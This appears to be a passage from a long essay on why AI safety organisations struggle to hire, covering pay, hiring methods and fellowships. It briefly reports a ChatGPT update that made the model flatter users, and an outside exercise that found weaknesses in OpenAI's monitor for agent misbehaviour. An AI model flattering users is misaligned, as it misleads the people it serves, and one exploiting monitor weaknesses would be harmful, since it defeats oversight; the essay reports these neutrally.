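In this example, that is 100 ÷ 0.5, or 200 vacancies. If employers reacted twice as fast, only 100 vacancies would remain, though pay would still rise by $20,000 a year. If demand stopped growing, the number of vacancies would halve every year.

The example assumes that new engineers appear as soon as pay rises. If training them takes longer than five years, higher pay can reduce vacancies only by making employers give up posts, and year 5 ends with 336 vacancies and a salary of about $282,000.

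Employers have a good reason to raise pay slowly. A company with 50 engineers that offers a newcomer $20,000 above its usual salary may have to give the existing 50 the same rise, which would cost $1 million a year. It may prefer to leave the post empty for a while.

Arrow also examined related jobs that people can switch between, as engineers can often do the work of mathematicians or physicists. Rising demand for one of these jobs usually raises pay in all of them, even where employers need no more people than before. So a non-profit evaluator can run short of engineers simply because technology companies want more of them.

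### Where the experienced people work

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded and runs METR, once listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical AI safety for years before they joined, and expected to be wrong about two of them. That is nearly as many people as METR employs. Of the 30, 21 had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or non-profits. The companies therefore employ many experienced people, but most of those on the list had come from other companies, and non-profits had fewer such people to lose.

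Safety research also competes with other work inside the companies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the jobs open at the companies in early March 2026. Within a year, jobs helping customers adopt AI had grown from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip design were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including roughly 120 for helping customers and 50 for research. One advert may lead to ten hires or none, so these figures show what the companies were looking for, not how many people they hired.

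### Engineers who work at the customer's office

Many of those jobs are called "forward deployed engineer". IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) describes this as a software engineer who works alongside customers to understand their needs and build or adapt software for them. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role well known. At a hospital, such an engineer might find out why nurses ignore an alarm, then change the program that raises it. McKinsey's "analytics translators" were supposed to do the first part of that job, but they didn't have to write the software.

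Monthly adverts for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 800% between January and September 2025, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Emerge as One of AI’s Fastest-Growing Jobs*. There were more than eleven times as many adverts from January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while adverts for all technology jobs rose by 13%, according to data from the labour-market firm Lightcast in Fore's (2026) *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley sends engineers straight to customers’ offices*.

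These percentages start from small numbers. *FDE arms race*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that the job site Indeed had 643 such adverts in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later. Estimates of the growth also differ. The Lightcast figures imply that adverts grew about fourfold from 2023 to 2025, but *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are Becoming the Delivery Layer for Enterprise AI* reports that LinkedIn found a 42-fold increase in these roles over the same period. Some of the growth is probably older jobs under a new title, since companies have long employed engineers to install software for clients.

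Even so, these employers want much the same people as safety and correctness research. By September 2026 OpenAI had separate groups of forward deployed engineers for healthcare, law and government, according to Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* (2026). Someone who can work with doctors to decide what a sepsis alarm should catch could also help a hospital install a chatbot. Tunguz cites an estimate that the number of candidates grew by only about 50% in a year, so demand grew much faster than supply, as in Arrow's model.

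Companies mostly can't meet this demand with graduates. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, based on job adverts, reports that the new roles require senior skills, while entry-level adverts have fallen by 70% since 2022. Aaron Levie, who heads the software company Box, is more hopeful and thinks students should prepare for these jobs. If he is right, the boom may eventually help safety research, because in five years many more engineers will have spent their careers working with doctors, lawyers or officials. For now, it gives such people another well-paid option. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them would otherwise have gone into safety or correctness research, and many may never have considered it.

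### What the jobs pay

METR's pay is a hard test of the view that other employers pay more, because few non-profits pay as well. In adverts open in June 2026, METR (2026) offered technical staff base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116, and said it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more. The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

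| Job | Pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, median advert | about $145,000 | Fore |
| Forward deployed engineer, median advert | over $188,000 | Fore |
| Forward deployed engineer at Palantir, median | $215,000 | Tunguz |
| Senior forward deployed engineer at an AI laboratory | $350,000–$550,000 | Tunguz |
| Cloud infrastructure engineer at METR | $286,000–$429,000 | METR |
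| Member of technical staff at METR | $286,000–$503,000 | METR |
| UK AI Security Institute, below senior leaders | up to about $195,000 | The Star |

The lowest salary in METR's range is nearly twice the salary in a typical advert for a software engineer, and about 50% more than in one for a forward deployed engineer. So ordinary technology companies don't outbid METR, though they may well outbid the small non-profits that told BlueDot they couldn't match big technology companies' pay. Universities usually pay much less than METR or the AI companies, but they can offer permanent posts and more freedom to choose what to study.

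The difference in pay between METR and the frontier companies is mainly stock. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI laboratories, but as a non-profit it has no shares to give. If a company offers a researcher a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $300,000 a year, METR's highest advertised salary is more than the company's salary but $197,000 less than its total offer. If the shares double in value before the researcher sells them, the difference grows to $497,000. The shares could also lose value, but people who expect AI to transform the economy are likely to expect them to rise.

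Forward deployed engineers may not get such shares. OpenAI and Anthropic now hire new ones through separate companies, and any stock they receive will probably not be in OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. That makes METR's offer look rather better for engineers in linking roles than for researchers.

Pay isn't the only thing that determines where people work. According to The Star, many people at the UK institute turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. But this only describes people who accepted the lower pay, and nobody knows how many others didn't apply because of the salary.

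### METR's search for staff

In August 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a lack of people was holding it back. Ideally, she would make the team many times larger. METR then had about 35 staff, according to the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's account of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

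METR plausibly has the money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months, enough to pay all 35 people METR's highest advertised salary for four years, ignoring other costs. A non-profit head who is still raising funds also has little to gain from saying that money isn't the problem.

But METR was still managing to hire. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions strong interest from candidates, new researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The previous year it had recruited a senior economist from OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR had about 30 staff when a journalist visited in the spring, so it grew by roughly five in four months. At that rate it would take nearly five years to triple in size.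 Barnes was talking about how much bigger the team needed to be, not about posts that nobody would take.

Her statement leaves three explanations open, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

METR may still pay too little, and it has acted as if it thinks so. An advert from March 2026 offered $250,000 to $450,000, and by June METR had raised both ends of the range by more than a tenth. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more company employees might join once there is a clear system of regulation, even though METR offers similar salaries but no stock. If he is right, some people are holding back because they don't know how much influence an outside evaluator will have, and a higher salary would do little to resolve that uncertainty.

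There may be too few qualified people, at least for research. METR says in an August 2026 advert for evaluation staff that it carried out the first independent safety evaluations in 2022, so hardly anyone could have had more than four years' experience of such work. Qualified people can't be that scarce for every post. METR's advert for an engineer to run its cloud systems asks for at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure but treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. Thousands of engineers must meet that requirement, but the job is in Berkeley and most of them already have good jobs elsewhere.

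Or METR may set its standards too high. Its advert for researchers describes people who notice subtle flaws in methods, write great papers and aren't put off by work nobody has done before. METR encourages people to apply even if they don't seem a perfect fit, and says they needn't have every skill it lists. It selects mainly through paid work tests, often followed by a trial of about two days in the office. This is sensible, because years of experience predict performance poorly. But the adverts don't include the pass mark, and a team of 35 that does sensitive work for governments and AI companies has reason to set it high.

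METR could settle much of this by publishing how many people pass its tests and how many of those decline its offers. If half the successful candidates went to AI companies, pay would be the likely explanation. If nearly everyone accepted but few passed, the problem would be either the candidates or the standards, and knowing how those who narrowly failed did in similar jobs elsewhere would help show which.

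Until then, the shortage that Arrow and Capron described seems to fit best. METR's pay and staff are both growing, but its work is growing faster, and the people it wants most have good alternatives. METR narrows its choice further by trying not to draw people from other useful safety work. Barnes has said only two or three of its employees had full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they joined. Another participant in the discussion disputed this and named 14 who had been around the field for years. Barnes replied that most of them had not held such jobs. If she is right, METR has grown largely by hiring people new to full-time technical safety work, which adds to the field's workforce but is slower than hiring from Anthropic.

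### Whether one senior post outside is worth more

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that he could have much more impact there than on a company's safety team. He wrote that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He had asked many people about the move, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him, though not all of them.

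The argument depends on what happens if the person turns the job down. Suppose a senior researcher would do work worth 100 points at a company, and the next candidate would do work worth 90. By taking the job, the researcher adds 10 points. At the institute the same person might do work worth only 60, but if the post would otherwise stay empty, all 60 are a gain. The gain at the company is larger when the candidates differ more, and a researcher with an idea that nobody else there would pursue might add far more than 10 points.

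Irving was recruiting when he wrote, and his own experience may not be typical. Someone who has spent years at two leading AI companies can probably afford a government salary more easily than an engineer with a new mortgage. Still, if he is right, outside organisations have something to offer besides money. An evaluator that can't match the shares a company offers can put a senior person in charge of work that nobody else would do, and a company with a hundred safety researchers has fewer such jobs.

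Many safety researchers reply that the companies have the models and the computing power. Outside researchers usually can't examine the internals of an unreleased model or repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies don't tell the UK institute's researchers how they train their top models, according to The Star. METR relies on companies for access and free computing credits.

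Irving used to accept much of this reply. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote when he left the institute in 2026, he says he had thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, and that he was setting it aside to advise the government. He now calls that a mistake. Some research is easiest to do at a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale. But people who work there easily come to see that work as the research that matters. Irving thinks this habit, company culture and some groupthink keep the companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow set of methods, which may not be enough. He moved on to start a non-profit that works on alignment.

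Outsiders' access has also improved a little. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Two people with three weeks' access found problems that OpenAI's much larger staff had missed, so a few senior posts outside can be worth filling. But OpenAI decided what they could see, and a company can withdraw such access more easily than it can stop paying a salary.

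## The view that capable applicants are turned away

The last of the five explanations is that capable people already apply for jobs in AI safety, but employers turn them away because they can't judge experience from other fields or are too afraid of hiring the wrong person. If so, raising pay would do little to help, but the field could ease its shortage within months by changing how it chooses staff.

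### Hundreds of applicants for one job

An AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one job running special projects. Yet posts in the field stay open for months, and employers say they can't find experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, offers an explanation for jobs outside research and policy, based on anecdotal evidence. Many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

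Part of the mismatch may be that beginners apply for senior jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. Meanwhile, interest among newcomers is growing fast. Kairos, an organisation that brings people into the field, reports that applications to SPAR, a research programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. If most of the 670 applicants were beginners, the employer could fairly say it had found few experienced people, but nobody has published a breakdown of the applicants by experience.

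The view is right only if employers reject capable applicants and then leave the job empty or give it to someone weaker. Rejections alone don't support it, since an employer with one job and twenty capable applicants has to reject nineteen.

### Eighteen people trying to get in

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 article by two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety themselves. It draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced people seriously trying to enter the field and seven with heads of organisations and people who help them find staff. Those 18 had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. The interviewers sorted the answers into themes, as they had for an earlier article based on a handful of employers.

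One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what the applicant had submitted. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning how to assess the kind of work they were hiring for. Some were early in their own careers, and some relied heavily on questions written by AI.

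Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test an applicant's values instead tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events the applicant had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Such questions can favour an ambitious graduate who has learned the vocabulary without caring much about the risks over a hospital manager who cares a great deal but has never heard it. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere.

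A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid for the field. In late 2025, employers had told MATS that policy candidates lacked knowledge of how government works. If both accounts are typical, some organisations are turning away people with the knowledge they say they need.

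Getting into the field can also take months of unpaid work. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes volunteering on the websites of two AI safety organisations while earning a living as a web designer. After six months she had promising leads but no paid contract. One reader replied that if demand were really so high, nobody would need to work unpaid to get a job, and compared the field to publishing, where many people compete for few posts.

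The interviews show that hiring can be slow and confusing, but they don't show how often it goes wrong. Most of the 18 professionals came to the study through the response to the first article, which had already described the way into the field as unreliable, so people who had moved easily had less reason to take part. The study didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Many wanted posts in operations, communications or policy, so their experiences are weak evidence about the shortage of engineers. No one checked whether the rejected applicants could have done the work.

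In the first article, which bears more directly on linking roles, employers disagreed about whether research managers need a research background. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without it, while another thought such a person could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and said this person learned the subject within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A sceptical reader doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring, which takes up senior staff's time.

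### Why a small team is afraid of a bad hire

In a team of ten, one poor hire is a tenth of the staff and may take up much of a supervisor's week. Impressive CVs are also an unreliable guide to performance. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well because they set sensible priorities and worked thoroughly. The employer was right to distrust CVs, and one that relied on them would probably have rejected the best candidate.

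A simple calculation shows how caution leads to long hiring processes. Hiring someone makes sense if

chance that the person is capable > harm from a bad hire ÷ (harm from a bad hire + benefit from a good one)

If a bad hire does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the employer needs to be more than 75% sure. Suppose that 20 of 670 applicants could do the job, and that each stage passes 80% of the capable applicants and 10% of the others. On average, this is who remains:

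| | Capable applicants | Others | Share who are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 650 | 3% |
| After one stage | 16 | 65 | 20% |
| After two stages | 12.8 | 6.5 | 66% |
| After three stages | 10.2 | 0.65 | 94% |

The employer needs three stages to be sure enough about an applicant, and by then it has rejected about half of the capable ones. This calculation assumes that errors at each stage are independent. If every stage favours people who talk well, the later stages delay the decision without making the employer much more certain.

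Now suppose that trusted colleagues recommend candidates, half of whom are capable. After one stage, 89% of those left are capable. Recommendations therefore save a cautious employer a lot of work. In nearly all the accounts that employers gave for the first article, personal connections were the most common route to a job. But if every employer hires this way, a capable stranger has little chance, even though each employer is acting sensibly.

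The calculation leaves out the harm done by slow hiring. A team that takes eight months to choose someone loses eight months of that person's work, and good candidates may take other jobs in the meantime. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has lost potential recruits this way during its months-long process. A reader of the interview study who had worked in financial services wrote that companies there mostly accept bad hires as a normal part of business and see unfilled posts as the bigger risk. Both bad hires and unfilled posts do more harm to a team of ten than to a large bank.

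Many organisations also have little time or expertise for choosing staff. Estimates of how long recruiters spend on an application range from 30 seconds to about five minutes, or between 6 and 56 hours for 670 applications. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, runs three or four hiring rounds at once, and its job advert *Hiring Manager* describes the organisation's capacity to vet applicants as a constraint. MATS planned to fill more than 40 posts within a year when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter in *Recruiting Lead*.

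### Applications written with AI

Reading applications more carefully helps less than it used to. Recruiters in the interview study had received CVs that matched the job advert so exactly that they couldn't be genuine, and some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happens when good applications become easy to write. They studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs. Before language models were common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a bid $26 lower, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once language models were in wide use, employers put far less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would complete the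 work.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. The most able fifth of workers got jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and an employer filling a permanent post can still interview applicants and test their work. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to.

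Tests of actual work used to be a good way to avoid this problem. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes one that Anthropic set for engineers who make programs run faster on AI chips. Candidates had four hours at home to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people took the test in a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its team for this work. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. This is the clearest evidence that employers who choose engineers by experience reject some very good ones, although Anthropic can't know how the people who failed the test would have done in the job.

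Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, then did better within the time limit than almost everyone who had taken the test. Hume wrote a harder, two-hour version, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score. The third version consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, which are harder for the models but much less like the job. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by the AI company Elicit, describes a similar experience. Opus 4.5 solved Elicit's new take-home test almost on the first attempt, and some candidates used AI to answer screening questions during live interviews.

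Models have improved a great deal since then, so short take-home tests are probably less useful to employers than they were. In-person trials are harder to cheat in, but they take more time for both sides. As written applications and home tests become less useful, a colleague's recommendation becomes more valuable, which puts outsiders at a further disadvantage.

### How many good people the best methods miss

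Even a well-designed hiring process rejects many capable people. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reassessed decades of research on how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Psychologists call this a method's validity and express it as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance.

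The new figures are lower than those in the standard 1998 summary, which put work samples at 0.54 and structured interviews at 0.51. Studying only people who were hired can make a method look weaker than it is, so researchers had adjusted the results upwards. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants, but about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom employers had usually chosen in other ways. The adjustment was mostly far too large for those studies. Critics reply that studies of existing staff sometimes need a substantial adjustment, so the true figures may be somewhat higher than the new ones.

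Suppose 1,000 people apply and an employer keeps the 100 with the highest scores and rejects the rest. The last column shows how many of the 100 best performers are among those kept, again assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. The correlations come from Sackett and colleagues.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Best 100 applicants whom the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
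| Choosing at random | 0 | 10 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 12 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 17 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 23 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 28 |
| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 40 |

An employer that relies on structured interviews, the best single hiring method, misses 72 of the 100 best applicants. Combining six methods, including structured interviews, questions about applicants' past and tests of reasoning, still misses 60.

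Results also vary widely between employers. In the middle 80% of settings, the correlation for structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66, which means employers keep between 16 and 44 of the best 100 applicants. Work samples have a lower average but vary less, and their range starts at 0.21. A small organisation that isn't confident of designing a good interview may therefore be safer with a work sample, provided applicants can't have an AI do it for them. For unstructured interviews, the range starts just below zero, so in about one setting in ten they predict nothing.

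So AI safety organisations almost certainly reject capable people, as every selective employer does. Ordinary selection errors therefore can't explain why this field would be shorter of staff than others. That would take evidence that AI safety organisations choose worse than most employers, or reject more people while posts stay empty. The inexperienced interviewers are some evidence of this, as is an account in the interview study of a work test built around one set of skills for a job that mainly needed another.

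It is hard to tell whether capable applicants are being turned away. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) once had 85 applicants for an engineering job, and their traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with who got an offer. The trial task may have revealed ability that didn't show on CVs, as Anthropic's test did, or the result may have been largely luck. Only the later careers of the rejected applicants could settle which explanation is right.

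### Four proposed changes

Some of the professionals in the interview study suggested that organisations use the same descriptions of jobs and skills. A reader who replied to Marais said that one organisation's chief of staff sets strategy while another's mostly does administrative work. Five professionals had seen adverts that combined several unrelated jobs. Clearer descriptions would take little effort and might reduce unsuitable applications.

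They wouldn't solve a problem that a hiring manager raised in the same discussion, which was how to attract skilled people of any age. Calling a job "senior" puts off talented young applicants, and asking for people who have done the same work excludes people who could learn it. Inviting anyone who thinks they can do the job mainly selects for self-confidence. Asking trusted friends for names works well, but it only reaches people those friends already know.

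Joint recruitment would let several organisations use one assessment. One interviewee recommended the former Presidential Management Fellowship of the US government as a model. Graduates in any subject took a single national test of writing, analysis and communication. Every federal agency recognised a pass, which led to two paid years in government. If 500 people each applied to five organisations and each application took four hours, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. A shared application would reduce this to 2,000 hours.

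The danger of a shared test is that every employer would reject the same capable applicants. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects one capable applicant in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five reject only about one capable person in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they all rely on a single test with the same error rate, they all reject one in five. Organisations could avoid most of this harm by passing on only the names of people who did well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly suggests letting people who narrowly miss a place on one programme go straight to the interview stage of another. Many applicants already agree to let employers share their details.

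More useful feedback, an issue seven interviewees raised, would help people decide whether to keep trying. Many candidates can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time. Writing to 670 people individually, at ten minutes each, would take about 112 hours, which is too much for most small teams. At least one organisation has instead sent general comments to everyone rejected at the same stage. A sensible compromise would be to add a few personal sentences for the last ten or so candidates, who are the most likely to succeed elsewhere.

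It is harder to say whether shorter trials would help. Some employers proposed four-week trials to MATS, which would let employers see more people at work, but someone with a job and a family can't easily leave for four weeks. Even tests lasting several days caused trouble for applicants in the interview study who lived far from the main centres and needed visas. Anthropic cut its take-home test from four hours to two, partly because waiting for applicants to find a free half-day delayed hiring by weeks.

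A better option for some jobs would be a short paid contract, which another reader suggested to Marais. A lawyer might review an organisation's standard agreements, for example, which would be useful even if the organisation didn't hire the lawyer. Short contracts suit self-contained tasks like this, but an engineer may need the whole contract just to learn the code, and a senior colleague has to find time to supervise.

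### Data on the people employers reject

To test the view, organisations would have to publish how long each post stayed open, how many applicants had the required experience, how many passed each stage and why the finalists were rejected. The view would look strong if several people passed every test of skill but were rejected over their fit with the community, and the post stayed empty. If hardly anyone passed a fair test of the work, the skills would be scarce.

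These figures wouldn't show whether the tests were fair. To check this, outside assessors could re-mark the finalists' work without knowing their names or careers. Employers could also advance a few randomly chosen applicants from just below the pass mark to the next stage, then compare them with those just above it. It would be easier to ask rejected finalists a year later what jobs they had and how they were doing, though success elsewhere wouldn't prove they would have done well in AI safety.

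No single non-profit hires enough people to test quickly whether its interviews predict job performance. If the true correlation between structured interview scores and performance is 0.42, an employer would need performance records for about 42 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For unstructured interviews, it would need about 215. An organisation that hires five people a year would wait eight years to test structured interviews, so twenty or thirty organisations would have to pool their records. The length of vacancies is much easier to measure. AIS Hiring Snapshot already collects open jobs from organisations' hiring systems, and repeating this every week would show how long each advert stays up.

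## Whether training can replace years in industry

Better hiring would help employers find people who already have the skills, but the field needs training to produce more of them. If the skills come only from industry, training that starts now won't help much before the 2030s. But a course or fellowship doesn't have to reproduce ten years at a technology company. Its graduates only need to be able to do useful work without much help, since most organisations lack senior staff to help them.

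### Fellowships

Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes mentored programmes as the most common way into a research job for people from outside the field. The programmes range from a month of lessons to two years of salaried research:

| Programme | Length | What people do there | Direct cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Learn the engineering that alignment research needs | Travel, housing and meals |
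| MATS | 12 weeks | Do research with a mentor from a major AI company | $15,000 stipend and $24,000 of computing |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Take a small team's project through to publication | £15,000 stipend |
| Astra | 5 months | Move into full-time safety work or found an organisation | $42,000 stipend |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Pursue their own research plans | $77,500–$570,000 in salary |

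The dollar amounts are the rates Larkin lists, multiplied by the length of each programme. They leave out mentors' time, which is probably the scarcest resource a fellowship uses.

In twelve weeks with a good mentor, a fellow can choose a question, run experiments, find out why the first ones were wrong and write up the later ones. That is much of what research employers want. But fellows seldom have to repair code that someone else wrote years ago, and nobody outside the project is affected if their code stops running overnight. This fits MATS's finding that its graduates were better placed for research jobs than for building safety measures into products.

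Many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Larkin cites rates of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which had more than 2,000 applications. Yet many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Their staff may be right that the remaining applicants aren't good enough, but with thousands of applications to read, they can't spend long on each one.

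*Talent Constraints* forecasts 2,000 to 2,500 completed research fellowships in 2026, by a somewhat smaller number of people because some do two. The whole field probably had only 1,000 to 2,000 workers at the end of 2025, so it is clearly not short of people with a few months of research training. There are far fewer programmes for security specialists, or for people who could manage projects and staff.

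### What became of MATS fellows

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. A separate tally of several programmes also came to about 80%, though its author gave reasons to distrust the number. *Talent Constraints* says the rate across all fellowships is probably not much higher than 80% and may well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

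MATS selects people who already want this career and who have beaten many other applicants for a place. Many of them would probably have found a job in the field anyway, so the training probably doesn't account for all of the 80%.

Suppose 100 fellows cost $39,000 each, or $3.9 million, and 80 of them end up in AI safety. If none of the 80 would have entered the field without the fellowship, it has added 80 people at $48,750 each. If 70 would have entered anyway, it has added ten people at $390,000 each. MATS would report the same 80% in both cases. A 2024 MATS report suggests that the program makes a large difference, according to *Talent Constraints*, but MATS has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

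Fellows who finished in 2022 also competed with far fewer people for jobs than those who finish in 2026, so the old rate may not last. The rate doesn't measure how many fellows became engineers who can work unsupervised, or how many took roles linking domain experts with machine-learning researchers.

The 80% figure could also understate how useful MATS is. If ten fellows in a hundred start organisations and each hires five people, they create 50 jobs that the figure doesn't include. But new organisations also need senior staff.

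A fellowship could measure what it adds by admitting some applicants at random. It would admit the clearly best applicants as usual, choose randomly among the next 40 for the last 20 places, and ask all 40 two years later what they were doing. With so many applicants close to the line, this would hardly lower the standard of the cohort. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80% in the share working in the field, the fellowship would need about 140 people in each group, which means seven cohorts, or seven fellowships running the trial at once.

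### Placements for experienced people

An engineer who has kept large systems running for fifteen years already understands outages, but needs to learn how models are trained and tested, and needs a way to show an AI safety employer that the experience carries over. A few programmes now exist for such people. The Anthropic Residency is a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Larkin added both to the list in the autumn of 2026, and it is too early to know what their participants will do afterwards.

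M3 fills an obvious gap. *Talent Constraints* cites an analysis of a specialist job board in which nearly half of the openings at AI companies called for information-security skills. It also found very few programmes that prepare people for this work. Evaluators also need security specialists as domain experts, so a graduate of M3 might suit either an engineering job or a linking role.

These placements may also show how much of the job is specific to AI. If a good engineer from a bank is useful to a safety team after six months, then the team mostly needed ordinary engineering, and the field can recruit from a very large pool. The pool is much smaller if the engineer still can't contribute by then. It would therefore be worth publishing what happens to participants, including those who go back to their old jobs.

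Anthropic's six-week residency gives a leader from another field enough time to learn what a safety team does, but hardly enough to change careers. It also gives Anthropic an early look at possible recruits, so it may do little for evaluators and public institutes. Senior people are expensive: six months' salary at the top rate of the MATS Residency is $142,500, nearly four times the cost of a MATS fellow's stipend and computing. That may still be good value if the person can soon supervise others.

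A US government scheme that let federal cybersecurity staff spend six to twelve months learning new skills at a different agency shows another difficulty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that eleven agencies advertised at least 106 places between 2023 and 2026 and received 634 applications, but only eight people completed a placement (MeriTalk, *GAO*, 2026). Many applicants hadn't obtained their own agency's permission, some lacked the qualifications, and agencies often preferred to move staff internally. The government has in effect stopped running the scheme.

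Many experienced people wanted to go, but their employers didn't want to lend them. A hospital or bank has even less reason than a federal agency to lend its best engineer. AI safety placements will therefore mostly attract people willing to resign, unless the placements are short enough to take during leave.

### Courses with a system to look after

Some university courses try to bring production work into the classroom. In Carnegie Mellon University's course on software engineering for machine learning, teams of students build a film-recommendation service for an imaginary streaming company. They deploy the service, monitor its performance and update the model while requests keep arriving. This exposes them to problems that people usually first meet in a job, such as data that change after the model has been trained and a teammate's code that breaks their own. But the customers are simulated,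 and students don't have to deal with the consequences of their design after the term ends.

Oregon State University goes further by giving students real clients. The US National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) compares the university's security clinic to a teaching hospital. For a year, as part of their degree, students look for intruders, respond to attacks and test defences for schools, local governments and non-profits that couldn't otherwise afford these services. Experienced professionals supervise them. The report gives no figures on how the clinic's graduates do compared with other students.

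A clinic for AI evaluation could work the same way. Students might test the chatbot that a school district plans to buy, with a teacher telling them which mistakes matter. They would learn to write requirements with a domain expert, which few courses teach, and the district would get a test it couldn't have paid for. As in a hospital, the number of professionals willing to supervise would limit the clinic.

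Simulated failures are the strongest reason to think that training can replace some years in industry. A simulator can stage ten serious failures in one term, while an engineer might wait five years to see that many at work. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for engine failures, which many pilots never experience in their careers. The number of times people have done a task seems to predict their performance better than how long they have worked, so ten staged failures could be worth more than two uneventful years at a technology company. According to NSF, the University of South Florida is trying something similar in computer security. Trainees work out what happened in realistic incidents, designed with a security company, without being told which tools or procedures to use.

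The objection to simulators is that they can stage only failures that somebody has already thought of. Students also know that something is about to break, whereas an engineer at work first has to notice that something is wrong. When OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flatter its users, for example, the hard part was deciding whether a vague feeling that something was wrong should stop a release. Simulators are probably much better for teaching people to handle outages than for teaching this kind of judgement.

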